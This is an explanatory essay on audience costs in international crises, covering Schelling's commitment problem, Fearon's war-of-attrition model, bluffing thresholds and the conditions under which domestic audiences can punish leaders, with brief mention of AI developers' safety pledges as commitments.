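# Audience costs and whether public commitments need an audience that can punish

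## What it takes for a threat or promise to be believed

An audience cost is the penalty that a watching group imposes on a leader who makes a public threat or promise and then goes back on it. The political scientist James Fearon introduced the term in 1994, when scholars of international crises wanted to know why one government should believe another's threats. That question is part of an older and more general problem about keeping one's word. Fearon argued that a leader who threatens in public and then backs down will suffer for it at home, and that the other side knows this. The reasoning extends to promises, and analysts have since applied it to the public commitments of companies, including AI developers.

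Suppose a leader tells a neighbouring state that he will go to war if it seizes one of his provinces. The threat is attractive when he makes it, because if it works, he keeps the province without fighting. If the neighbour seizes the province anyway, the threat has failed, and he must decide whether to fight. Having made the threat changes neither how damaging a war would be nor the value of the province.

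Suppose the province is worth 40 to the leader, a war would do him 100 worth of harm, and he would have an even chance of winning the province back. Fighting then brings him an expected 20 − 100 = −80, while letting the province go brings him 0 from that point on, so he lets it go. The neighbour can work this out in advance and will discount the threat. This is called the commitment problem. Keeping one's word may be the worse option when the time comes, and because others can foresee this, they have little reason to believe the threat or promise in the first place.

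The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its classic statement in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He observed that someone may make a threat that is never in his interest to carry out, whether he considers it beforehand or after the other side has defied him. He can still benefit from committing himself to the threat in advance, because if it convinces the other side, he never has to carry it out.

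American policy in the early Cold War had this problem. In 1954 the United States announced that it might answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts the worry that followed, which Schelling shared, that if an attack came, Washington would have to choose between suicide and surrendering an ally's territory. An adversary could guess that it would surrender the territory.

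### When a pledge holds

For the leader to fight over the province, giving way has to become more expensive. Let g be the gain from breaking the pledge, reckoned at the moment of choice, and let c be the cost of breaking it. The pledge holds if

c ≥ g

(When the two are equal, the leader is indifferent, and we assume by convention that he keeps his word.) In the example, g is 80, the loss he avoids by staying at home. He fights if backing down would lose him his office, which he values at 90, but stays at home if it would bring only a week of bad headlines, a loss of perhaps 5.

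Schelling gives the example of a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him but for which he would like to pay no more than $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, simply stating that limit is useless, because the buyer would still be $1,000 ahead at $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now leave him worse off than not buying, since he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller therefore has to accept $16,000 or keep the house. If the forfeit were only $3,000, the seller could hold out for $16,900, and the buyer would still be $100 better off after paying both the price and the forfeit.

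If both sides know g, a penalty that is too small therefore makes a commitment no more believable, and only leaves the person who breaks his word worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) works through a game in which one player needs a penalty of more than 3 to make a threat credible and the other needs more than 4. If the only available penalties lie between those figures, only the first player can make a credible threat.

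In practice nobody knows g exactly. It depends on the leader's resolve, meaning how willing he is to fight, or to bear other costs, rather than give way. A leader who valued the province at 300 would fight even if backing down carried no penalty, because half of 300 exceeds the 100 that the war costs. A leader who values it at 40 can give the same speech, so the neighbour has to work out which kind of leader it faces.

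### Binding and being believed

A pledge is binding if it makes its maker keep to a course that he would otherwise have left. It is credible if others believe, with good reason, that he is likely to carry it out. These two properties are easy to confuse, but a pledge often has only one of them.

A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is credible because he would want to call them anyway, not because his words bind him. Schelling prefers to call such a statement a warning and to reserve "threat" for cases where the speaker would rather not do what he says he will do.

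Britain's guarantee to Poland comes close to the opposite case. On 31 March 1939, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that if Germany clearly threatened Polish independence and the Poles resisted, his government would "feel themselves bound at once" to give Poland all the support in its power. Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, could not accept that Chamberlain would make any firm commitment in Eastern Europe, according to *What's the context* (2019), an article on the British government's history blog. Britain declared war on Germany that September.

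The example is imperfect because Maisky doubted that Chamberlain would make a commitment at all, which is not quite the same as doubting that he would keep one. Britain also had its own reasons to fight Germany by then, so it is hard to say how much the pledge mattered. The house sale is a clearer example. A buyer who makes his $5,000 bet but cannot prove it to the seller has given up his freedom to pay more and gained nothing, because the seller has no reason to believe him.

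### Cheap talk, tied hands and sunk costs

The simplest way for a sincere leader to distinguish himself from an insincere one is to say that he means it. Economists call this cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) define in *Cheap Talk* as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable.

Cheap talk can be worth believing. If Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is heading for, and they want to eat together, she has no reason to mislead him and he has every reason to believe her. But a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid post whether or not she can do it will claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. A leader threatening a neighbour with war is usually more like the applicant, since he would like the neighbour to think him resolute whether or not he is.

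Diplomats nevertheless rely on talk a good deal. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes how Germany conveyed its position to Russia through private diplomatic channels. German leaders did not stake their reputation before a domestic audience or incur any explicit cost, and their statements were too noncommittal for anyone to think the leaders now had to fear being caught bluffing.

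When talk fails, a leader can send a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Tying hands means taking a step that will hurt the leader only if he later goes back on it. A dieter does this when he bets a friend that he will not break his diet, and a president does it when he threatens war in front of voters who will hold a retreat against him. Sinking costs means taking a loss at once, whatever the leader does later. Examples are a student paying for a long and difficult course to show employers that she is able, and a government mobilising troops.

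Tying hands raises c, while a sunk cost leaves both c and g unchanged. If the leader in the example spends 20 on a military parade near the border, the 20 is gone whether he fights or not, and fighting still leaves him 80 worse off than giving way. The parade can work only as evidence that he cares about the province, since a leader who cared little about it would not have spent the money. Sinking costs can therefore make a threat credible without binding anyone to it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them.

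Real signals tend to mix the two. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation costs money whatever happens next but also improves the odds of winning. If it raises the leader's chance of recovering the province from one half to three quarters, the value of fighting rises from −80 to −70 and g falls by 10, which helps but is not nearly enough to make him fight.

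Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found experimentally that a cheap hand-tying signal was no more credible than a free one, while an expensive one was much more credible. This is roughly what the condition c ≥ g predicts. But sunk costs produced the same pattern, which the condition does not explain. Perhaps participants judged signals only by the size of the cost.

Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs, even though tying hands increases the risk of war. Reiter argues that in practice they mostly avoid it, because a leader with tied hands may be dragged into a war that he should have stayed out of. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a signatory stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. His argument does not imply that tying hands would be ineffective, since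 he thinks leaders avoid it partly because some forms of it would bind them too tightly.

### Threats and promises of restraint

The leader in the example threatened to do something costly. Many pledges instead commit their maker to give up something attractive. A company's safety pledge usually commits it to hold back a product it could otherwise sell.

The condition for keeping a promise of restraint is the same, but g now measures temptation. Farrell and Rabin give a small example in which Susan and Roberto work on a joint project. If both work hard, each gets 7. If both slack, each gets 6. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Susan promises to work hard. Whatever Roberto does, she will be better off by exactly 1 if she breaks the promise, so g is 1. The promise by itself costs nothing to break, so c is 0, and Roberto should ignore it. A penalty of 1 would be enough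 to change that. (Real people do somewhat better than this. Farrell and Rabin cite studies in which players with moderate stakes behave as though they want to cooperate so long as the other does.)

The main difference between threats and promises of restraint is that a successful threat never has to be carried out, while a successful promise has to be kept, at some sacrifice to whoever made it. Schelling concludes that an oversized threat is merely superfluous, while an oversized promise is wasteful. The timing also differs. The leader who makes a threat has to choose whether to carry it out only once, if the neighbour defies the threat. Someone who has promised restraint faces the choice for as long as the temptation lasts, and the temptation may grow, so a penalty that comfortably exceeded g on the day of the promise can fall short of it two years later.

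A broken promise of restraint is also easier to hide than an unfulfilled threat. If a leader threatens war and then doesn't fight, everyone can see that there is no war. But a government might cheat on a disarmament agreement without anyone finding out, and Schelling thought that many of the technical difficulties of arms inspection came from this problem. Even a very large penalty won't deter a government that expects to hide its cheating.

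Belief matters less to some promises than it does to threats. If a leader is bound to carry out a threat that his opponent doesn't believe, he ends up in the war he meant to prevent. A company bound by a promise of restraint still has to keep it, so the people its product might have harmed are safer even if they never trusted the company. Belief matters more when the promise is made to a rival. Schelling imagines a nation about to acquire an overwhelming weapon for surprise attack. The nation may have good reason to forswear the weapon, if it can find any way to do so, because an enemy that doesn't believe in its restraint may attack first while it still can.

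### Where the cost comes from

All these devices involve giving up some freedom of choice. Schelling's central insight, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was that a bargainer can gain by doing so, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The house-buyer gets his price because he has made it ruinous for himself to pay more. A union's negotiators can hold out for $2 an hour if they have first stirred up the members so much that they would throw out any negotiator who settled for less. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a founding work of game theory.

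In both cases somebody is ready to impose the penalty, the third party by collecting on the bet and the members by voting out their negotiators. Schelling's 1956 essay suggests that a convincing promise may be impossible when no penalty can be imposed. It mentions, among other circumstances, a law that will not enforce the agreement, a contractor with no assets to pay damages, and the lack of an "audience" to which one can pledge one's reputation.

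But people who can impose a penalty can also waive it. The seller of the house might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. Some commitments seem to need no enforcer at all. Schelling mentions the smoker who takes a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. Nobody has to punish him for weakening, because the nearest shop is far away. The familiar military example is the army that burns its bridges.

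CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this theory to AI. It counts public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. The investments are costly whatever happens afterwards, but a public commitment ties its maker's hands only if breaking it would carry a cost. This raises the same question of whether that cost must come from people who are able to impose it.

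## How the cost of backing down makes a threat believable in Fearon's model

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) assumes that people at home will punish a leader for backing down, and works out how two governments would behave if both knew this. He models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which the side that gives up first loses the prize.

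### A contest of endurance

In Fearon's model, two states want the same province. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which means holding out in public a little longer. If either attacks, each state bears the cost of a war minus what it can expect to win. If one leader backs down, the other gets the province, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost that grows with the length of the confrontation. A leader who fights incurs no audience cost. Each leader knows his own cost of war but can only guess his rival's.

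Suppose the province is worth 100 to each state, and each leader knows only that the rival's cost of war lies between 0 and 150, with every figure equally likely. The two states differ only in how fast the cost of backing down rises. It rises by 10 with every week of confrontation in state A, where voters follow the crisis closely, and by 5 in state B.

After seven weeks, A's leader would lose 70 by backing down. If he would lose 40 in a war, he would now rather fight. If he would lose 120, he would still rather back down, but he would have lost much less by doing so in the first week. His only reason for waiting is that B might give up first.

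In Fearon's model, a crisis reaches a point after which neither side will back down. Once a leader is sure that his rival will never give up, he gains nothing by waiting, so if he is going to back down, he does it at once. The rival can reason the same way. The last leaders willing to back down on each side therefore do so at about the same time, and anyone still holding out after that would rather fight.

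Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates Fearon's result compactly. Let t* be the time after which nobody quits, c the amount that each week adds to a leader's audience cost, and F(x) the probability that his cost of war is below x. A leader whose cost of war is below ct* never backs down, and one whose cost is above ct* backs down before t*. The probability that a leader never backs down is therefore

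F(ct*)

In the example, t* is ten weeks. Backing down then would cost A's leader 100 and B's leader 50. A's leader therefore never backs down if war would cost him less than 100, which has a probability of two thirds. For B's leader, the cut-off is 50 and the probability is one third. The crisis ends in war if both hold out, which happens two times in nine.

(The ten weeks come from the rates at which leaders give up. At the start, one more week costs A's leader 10 and gives him a chance at a prize of 100, so he is willing to wait only if B is giving up at a rate of about 10 per cent a week. B's leader risks only 5, so A has to give up at only half that rate. Both rates fall somewhat as the crisis goes on. At this pace it takes ten weeks for all the leaders of A who would ever back down, a third of the total, to do so. B would lose only half of its possible leaders in that time, although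 two thirds of them are unwilling to fight in the end. The surplus has to give up at the very beginning, and so B concedes immediately with probability one third.)

Escalation reveals resolve because less resolved leaders back down as the crisis goes on. Before the crisis, B puts the chance that A's leader will never back down at two thirds. After he has held out for five weeks, B should put it at five sixths, and after ten weeks B can be certain. Anyone can announce on the first day that he will never give in, but fewer leaders are willing to hold out while the penalty for backing down grows every week.

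### Why resolved leaders threaten more readily

A companion article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994), reduces the crisis to four steps. A challenger decides whether to threaten, a defender decides whether to answer with a show of force, the challenger decides whether to go ahead, and the defender decides whether to fight. Resolved defenders answer with a show of force more often than unresolved ones because they would rather fight than back down, so they don't have to worry about the cost of backing down. Some challengers with little desire for war still try what Fearon calls a limited probe, in which they threaten and then withdraw if they meet resistance.

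A show of force in this model ties the defender's hands, and other scholars had suggested calling such signals "bridge burning". Fearon accepted the image but cautioned that the opponent may be unsure whether the bridge has really burned. For this reason, the challenger's learning in the four-step game is often incomplete. A show of force rightly makes the challenger more cautious, but the challenger may still be unable to tell whether the defender would fight.

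Fearon also concluded from the war-of-attrition model that once a crisis has begun, visible differences in military strength, or in how much each side has at stake, have no direct effect on who backs down. Many students of international politics would have found this surprising. In the companion article, he explains why such differences can mislead. If a challenger can see before the crisis that the defender cares a great deal about the territory, he will leave it alone unless he is more than moderately determined. The challengers who go ahead anyway are therefore unusually determined, so a defender with obviously strong interests may find that his threats often fail once he has to make them.

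### The hypothesis about democracies

In the model, the outcome of a crisis depends on whose audience costs rise faster. In the example, A and B want the province equally and have the same prospects in war, yet A is twice as likely to hold out to the end. On average, an unresolved leader of A gains 33 from the crisis, and an unresolved leader of B gains nothing.

Fearon suggested that democracies are usually in A's position, because voters can remove a leader more easily than subjects can remove a dictator. If so, democracies should be less likely to back down in a public confrontation and should communicate their intentions more clearly. He thought this might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state arms to protect itself and so frightens the other. Two democracies should also need fewer rounds of escalation to learn each other's intentions.

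The model has a number for how fast the cost of backing down grows, but no elections or parliaments. The claim that this number is higher for democracies is a separate hypothesis, which researchers have since tested against the historical record. Politicians disagree about it. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, asked British members of Parliament which kind of leader would be more likely to lose power at home after backing down. 46 per cent chose democratic leaders, 32 per cent chose dictators, and the rest saw no difference.

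### When it pays to bluff

Tomz also sets out a simpler version of the theory, with a single threat, which makes the effect of the penalty's size easier to see. A leader may threaten or stay silent. If he threatens, his rival may yield or resist. If the rival resists, the leader must fight or back down.

In this example, the prize is worth 100, and a war would be worth −30 to an unresolved leader. He gets 0 if he stays silent and −a if he makes a threat and then backs down. In the condition c ≥ g, c is the cost of breaking his word, which is a, and g is the gain from breaking it, which is the 30 he saves by not fighting.

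Let q be the probability that the rival yields. If a is below 30, the leader will back down when the rival resists, so his threat is a bluff. It is worth making if

100q − a(1 − q) > 0, or q > a/(100 + a)

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 1/11, so the leader should bluff even if he expects the rival to resist nine times out of ten. With a penalty of 30, the threshold rises to 3/13, or about 23 per cent. Above a penalty of 30, the formula no longer applies, because the leader would rather fight and get −30 than back down.

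| Cost of backing down | If the rival resists, the leader | He then loses | A threat pays if the rival yields with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | backs down | 10 | 1/11 (9%) |
| 20 | backs down | 20 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 30 | fights | 30 | 3/13 (23%) |
| 50 | fights | 30 | 3/13 (23%) |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 20 makes bluffing less attractive. Raising it from 30 to 50 has no effect on whether a leader threatens, because at those levels he fights when his rival resists and so never incurs the penalty. If he faces a penalty of 50 and expects his rival to yield half the time, he will make the threat, since an even chance of gaining 100 outweighs an even chance of losing 30 in a war. Half the time, he will end up in a war he would have avoided by keeping quiet.

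The rival has good reason to believe the threat because backing down would now be worse for the leader than fighting. The same penalty creates the problem of lock-in: if the rival misjudges the leader, or cares about the province so much that no threat would stop it, he will go to war to avoid backing down.

### Tying hands compared with sinking costs

Fearon returned to this problem in 1997, when he compared tying hands with sinking costs and found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. A leader who creates an audience cost or pays for a mobilisation doesn't give way when challenged. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model of the same kind. With the numbers above, that model's conditions show why Fearon preferred tying hands despite the greater risk of war.

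Suppose a fifth of rivals would yield to a threat they fully believed, while the others would press on. An unresolved leader could then gain 20 on average by passing for a resolved one. A resolved leader who uses a sunk cost to rule this out has to spend 20 on a parade. If he uses an audience cost instead, the penalty has to be 25, because an unresolved leader would incur it four times out of five and lose 20 on average. This penalty is larger than the spending on the parade, but the resolved leader never incurs it because he fights if challenged. The audience cost therefore saves him the 20 without making war more likely.

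Now suppose that half of rivals would yield. To make bluffing unprofitable, the parade would have to cost 50, or the penalty for backing down would have to reach 100. But once the penalty reaches 30, the unresolved leader would rather fight than back down, so he makes the threat and intends to carry it out. This is worth 35 to him on average, while silence was worth nothing, and the resolved leader saves the 50 he would have spent on the parade. Both kinds of leader are better off, but if half of all leaders are resolved, the chance of war doubles from a quarter to a half, because unresolved leaders now fight too. The leaders' gains don't account for the harm these wars do to everyone else.

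Fearon's finding that nobody bluffs depends on leaders being able to create a large enough penalty for backing down. Sawada and colleagues ask what happens when they can't. If the most a leader can put at stake is 10, and half of rivals would yield to a threat they fully believed, unresolved leaders start to bluff. More of them bluff until rivals are so sceptical that they yield only one time in eleven, the threshold in the table, or until every unresolved leader is bluffing. This hurts resolved leaders, because rivals who would have yielded had they known the leader was resolved now test the threat and end up in a war. War is therefore more likely than with sunk costs, even though the penalty is too small to force anyone to carry out a threat.

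A somewhat larger penalty for backing down can leave the state worse off. If every leader who lacks resolve bluffs both before and after the increase, rivals learn nothing more from a threat, and the leaders whose bluffs fail suffer a larger penalty. In another exception to Fearon's result, Slantchev found that some leaders bluff when they signal by mobilising.

Sawada and colleagues suggest a way round the difficulty for states with weak audiences. Before it knows how much a future dispute will matter, a government could commit itself, perhaps by law, to a schedule of small, visible and slightly costly actions that depend on how much it turns out to care. Because the schedule fixes which signal the government sends at each level of concern, the signals no longer have to be costly enough to deter imitators. But the proposal relies on a different kind of commitment, since someone still has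 to make the government follow the schedule when it would prefer to exaggerate.

### Prizes that can be divided

All of these models assume that one side gets the whole prize. Most disputed territory can be divided, and Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) argue in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* that this changes what a public commitment does.

Suppose a claimant and a holder are dividing a province worth 100, and a war would be worth 30 to each of them. The claimant will accept any share of at least 30, and the holder would give up as much as 70 to avoid a war. Now the claimant announces publicly that he will not settle for less than 55, and he would lose 25 at home if he backed down. He will turn down an offer of 54, because the penalty would leave him with 29, which is worse than fighting. The holder has to give him 55 to avoid a war. She has learned nothing new about him, but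 he has raised the smallest share he will accept, much as Schelling's union negotiators made themselves harder to satisfy by stirring up their members.

The holder can do the same. In 2005 Leventoğlu and Tarar found that when two negotiators would face about the same penalty for breaking a public commitment, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by making a commitment whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither could make one. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2009) extends the argument to war. If the holder in the example has also promised her voters to keep at least 55, with the same penalty for breaking her promise, the two sides need 110 between them and have only 100. They fight, and each ends up with the equivalent of 30, when an even split would have given each of them 50.

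Neither side in this example is bluffing or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's model, war happens because leaders start out uncertain of each other's resolve, but here it can happen even when they know everything. The two authors see this as a reason to negotiate in secret, since leaders who haven't told their voters what to expect can still accept a compromise.

The 2008 paper finds that public commitments are a poor way to remove uncertainty. Suppose the holder doesn't know whether the claimant is weak and would settle for 30, or strong and would take no less than 50. If the strong claimant publicly insists on 60 to set himself apart, the weak one can copy him and get 60 as well. To prevent this, the strong claimant has to demand more than the holder would ever give. The holder then knows he is strong, but they go to war anyway.

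A moderate commitment can still prevent a war without revealing whether the claimant is strong. Suppose the holder thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he is. Offering 50 leaves her with 50 for certain. Offering 30 leaves her with 70 if he is weak and a war worth 30 to her if he is strong, which averages 54. She therefore offers 30, and there is a 40 per cent chance of war. But if both kinds of claimant have publicly committed to at least 40, and would lose more than 10 by accepting less, she must offer at least 40 to satisfy even a weak one. Offering 40 would leave her with only 48 on average, so she offers 50 and there is no war.

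Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, conclude that audience costs can make war less likely even when they are too small to commit a leader to a fight he would otherwise have avoided. This seems to contradict what Sawada and colleagues found about small penalties, but the two papers make different comparisons. Sawada and colleagues compare small audience costs with sunk costs in a dispute over an indivisible prize. Tarar and Leventoğlu compare them with no public commitment, in a bargaining model where the holder can avoid war by making a better offer. The benefit of a small penalty therefore depends heavily on whether the two sides have room to compromise.

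### When faster-growing costs are a handicap

In Fearon's model, a state is always better off with an audience that punishes more severely, so Fearon inferred that both democratic and authoritarian leaders would want one. But leaders don't act as if this were generally true. Özyurt points out that President George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait in 1990, while Bush and President Clinton both kept American policy on Bosnia vague.

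Özyurt's explanation turns on where resolve comes from. In Fearon's model, a leader holds out to the end because war would cost him less than backing down, so faster-growing audience costs automatically make more leaders hold out. Özyurt assumes instead that a fraction z of leaders will never back down for reasons of their own, for example because they are convinced that politicians at home would refuse to ratify a concession. This fraction is the same in both states. Everyone else is flexible and may bluff. If v is the value of the prize and w the cost of war, the state whose audience costs grow faster has the advantage only if

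v/w > z/(1 − z)

In the earlier example, state A's audience costs rise by 10 a week and state B's by 5. If half of the leaders on each side are unbending, the right-hand side is 1. When war costs 30, the left-hand side is above 3, so A has the advantage, as in Fearon's model, and B concedes at the start 35 per cent of the time. When war costs 300, the left-hand side falls to a third, so B has the advantage and A concedes at the start 25 per cent of the time.

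The reversal happens because the two sides acquire reputations for being unbending at different speeds. Waiting hurts A more than it hurts B, so A's flexible leaders are willing to wait only if B's flexible leaders are giving up quickly. A leader of B who is still holding out after most flexible ones would have given up is therefore probably unbending. A becomes certain of this after ten weeks, whereas B would need twenty weeks to become certain about A. These reputations hardly matter when war would do little damage, because after three weeks A's flexible leader would rather fight than back down, and B has to take that into account.

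The result requires many unbending leaders. They must make up more than a quarter of all leaders if war costs three times the value of the prize, and more than three quarters if it costs 30 times. The result also concerns how fast the penalty grows. Özyurt finds that a penalty that starts higher and grows no faster than the rival's always helps. He does not regard his model as a case against audience costs, and it leaves Fearon's basic mechanism in place. But it undermines the inference that a state with a more easily angered public must be the stronger bargainer.

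### The punishment that the model assumes

These models represent the audience as a cost of backing down, given either by a single number or by a line that rises with time. The leaders on both sides know the size of this cost. Fearon attributes it to domestic audiences who care whether their leaders succeed in foreign policy, but those audiences make no choices in the game.

It is unclear whether real voters would behave like this. Tomz recounts that some scholars think the penalty could be zero, because citizens may understand that bluffing is sometimes sensible or may care only about how the crisis turned out. Others think citizens might reward a leader for having tried before he conceded. In the bluffing example, the leader who backs down has kept his country out of a war that was not worth fighting, and the model does not explain why his voters would want to punish him for it.

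## What an audience needs before it can punish a leader

The single penalty in these models stands for a series of events, any of which may fail to happen. When a leader backs down, people at home have to find out, object, and do something that hurts him. The c in the condition c ≥ g is therefore an expected cost:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of punishment × size of penalty

(The chance of punishment here means the chance that the audience punishes a breach it has noticed.)

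Suppose a leader would gain 40 by breaking a promise and lose 100 if he were removed from office. If there is an 80 per cent chance that voters notice the breach, and a 40 per cent chance that they then remove him, his expected loss is 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32, so he breaks the promise. If voters were certain to notice, his expected loss would rise to 40, just enough to make him keep it. With the original odds, he would have to value his office at 125 for the expected loss to reach 40.

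The chance of punishment can be only 40 per cent even when each step towards it is more likely than not. If there is an 80 per cent chance that voters mind the breach, a 62.5 per cent chance that they can then organise against the leader, and an 80 per cent chance that they still want to when the time comes, the chance of all three is 40 per cent.

For an audience to punish a leader, and for the other side to count on it, the audience must

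1. see both the commitment and the breach;
2. disapprove of the breach;
3. be able to act together;
4. hold something that the leader values;
5. still want to punish him afterwards; and
6. meet these conditions visibly enough for the other side to know it.

The formula doesn't include what the rival knows, because that affects whether the rival believes the leader's threat, not whether the threat binds the leader.

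### Seeing the breach

A leader who has quietly dropped a threat would like voters to think that he never quite made it, or that the rival gave him what he wanted. Potter and Baum argued in 2010 that voters therefore need sources of information he can't manipulate, as well as the power to vote him out. They thought scholars had overlooked this because nearly all democracies have a free press. Many autocracies hold elections, but few tolerate dissenting journalists.

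The opposition has a strong incentive to expose a leader's retreat, but also to denounce him when he has done nothing wrong. Slantchev (2006) models this problem in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*. In the model, a leader has adopted a policy, and he and the opposition know whether it is good, but voters don't. He can drop the policy or continue it. If he continues, the opposition can endorse or denounce it, and he can silence the opposition, though doing so hurts him.

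If silencing the opposition is easy, the leader would do it whatever the policy's quality, so the opposition endorses everything and voters learn nothing. If silencing it is very hard, the opposition can speak freely, but voters still learn nothing because they expect it to say whatever might win it office. The opposition tells the truth only between these extremes, where only a leader with a good policy finds it worthwhile to silence critics, so the opposition denounces only bad policies. In Slantchev's numerical example, this requires a cost of repression between about 0.66 and a little over 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, with voters evenly divided in their expectations of the leader.

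In the free society of this model, the press, unlike the opposition, can inform voters about bad policies, even if its reports are often wrong. When voters are already about 80 per cent confident in a policy and the press rarely exposes a bad one, a leader with a bad policy always sticks to it. With a moderately better press, he sticks to it only about one time in four. Voters who already trust a leader discount bad news about him, so Slantchev expects popular leaders to struggle to generate audience costs.

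These results come from a model that leaves out the foreign rival. Potter and Baum (2014), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, tested a related idea against conflict data. Electoral rules influence how many major parties a country has, and more parties mean more people with an interest in publicising the leader's blunders. This helps only if the public has access to the mass media. Potter and Baum found that leaders of countries with both features had more success with their threats. They trust the opposition more than Slantchev does, though the media are essential to both explanations.

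A small audience may not need newspapers. The members of a politburo, the committee that runs a communist party, generally know what their leader threatened and whether he went through with it.

Leaders sometimes avoid the audience on purpose. The political scientists Shuhei Kurizaki and Austin Carson have argued that secret diplomacy and covert operations can prevent unwanted escalation, because they protect leaders from a public backlash that might push them into war. If a secret threat has only a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the expected audience cost of abandoning it in the example above falls from 32 to 4. This makes it easier for the leader to back down, but a rival who knows this has less reason to believe the threat.

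Keren Yarhi-Milo, another political scientist, describes how a secret agreement with an enemy can be evidence that a leader is sincere. If his own public would hate the terms, the enemy can hurt him at any time by publishing them, and he has accepted that risk. The audience still matters even though it doesn't know about the agreement, because the enemy can inform it.

### Minding the breach, and being able to hurt the leader

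A leader's threat ties his hands only if people at home think worse of him for threatening and then backing down than for backing down without having threatened. Survey respondents often do, but Slantchev observes that public opinion in a crisis more often opposes escalation than demands it. Voters who would punish the leader more for fighting than for backing down make his threat less credible.

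The audience also needs something it can take away from the leader. Voters have little hold over a president in a final term who does not care about the party's future, or over one who is certain to lose the next election.

One leader may be more likely than another to be punished but have less to lose. Slantchev cites Kenneth Schultz's argument that democratic leaders are easier to remove than authoritarian ones but suffer less when removed. For example, a prime minister who values office at 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of losing it faces an expected loss of 40, the same as a dictator with a 10 per cent chance of losing 400. Democracies therefore do not necessarily have higher audience costs just because voters can easily dismiss a leader.

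### Acting together

An angry, well-informed audience may still be unable to act. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, identifies three factors that determine whether a leader can generate audience costs: whether some group at home can and will coordinate to punish him, whether it disapproves of backing down, and whether outsiders can see that punishment is possible. She finds no clear reason why a politburo should mind a retreat less than voters do, so the differences between regimes should come from coordination and visibility.

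Weeks compares removing a leader to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose two ministers would each gain 10 by overthrowing the leader together. A minister who moves alone goes to prison and loses 50, and one who does nothing gets 0. Each will move only if he thinks there is at least a five in six chance that the other will too. If the leader could only demote a failed plotter, who would then lose 5, a one in three chance would be enough.

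If the ministers could talk freely, they would agree to act, since neither has a reason to mislead the other. A leader prevents this by finding out who is disloyal and punishing them, so that ministers who want him gone pretend otherwise. According to Weeks, the ministers' ability to coordinate therefore depends heavily on who controls the secret police. Stalin controlled it himself, but Khrushchev did not. His colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB and majorities in the party's leading bodies.

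Ministers must also expect to survive the leader's fall. Nearly all senior Soviet officials kept their posts when Khrushchev lost his. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, chose many of his most trusted ministers from humble backgrounds, and they stood to lose everything if he fell. A leader might try to buy off disgruntled colleagues. Weeks replies that colleagues who are free to organise can limit his control of the money, and that if he does pay them, the payment is still a cost of backing down.

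### Being visible to the other side

Weeks considers visibility an easy requirement to meet. Foreign governments only need to be able to tell whether the leader rules alone, and they can do that without opinion polls or minutes of politburo meetings. *The Times* of London reported on Khrushchev's political troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis, and foreign newspapers covered leadership changes in Argentina, where the military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

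New regimes have more difficulty showing that their leaders can be punished. A constitution may allow parliament to dismiss the president, but until someone has tested the rule, foreigners can't be sure that he would go. Such a leader might face a serious risk if he backed down and still be unable to convince anyone of it.

Ramsay (2004), in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, uses a model to show how open domestic opposition during a crisis can reveal to a rival what the government knows about its own position. In Slantchev's account, though, the opposition reveals almost nothing in a free society. Slantchev attributes the difference partly to his assumption that the opposition wants office above all else, whereas Ramsay's has a second concern that restrains it. In Ramsay's account, a threat can become more credible because of what the opposition says about it, whether or not voters would punish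 the leader for backing down.

### Which autocracies qualify

Weeks uses a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes to identify which autocracies meet her conditions. In single-party regimes the party controls access to high office, and in military regimes officers rise mainly by merit and seniority. In both, insiders can usually act against a leader without ruining themselves. In personalist regimes, such as those of Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung, the leader controls both the security forces and appointments.

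Geddes does not classify monarchies, so Weeks divides them by whether the royal family rules as a group. A ruling family can remove a king who endangers the dynasty, but a king who rules alone, like the Shah of Iran, resembles a personalist dictator. Regimes less than three years old, democratic or not, fail Weeks's test of visibility.

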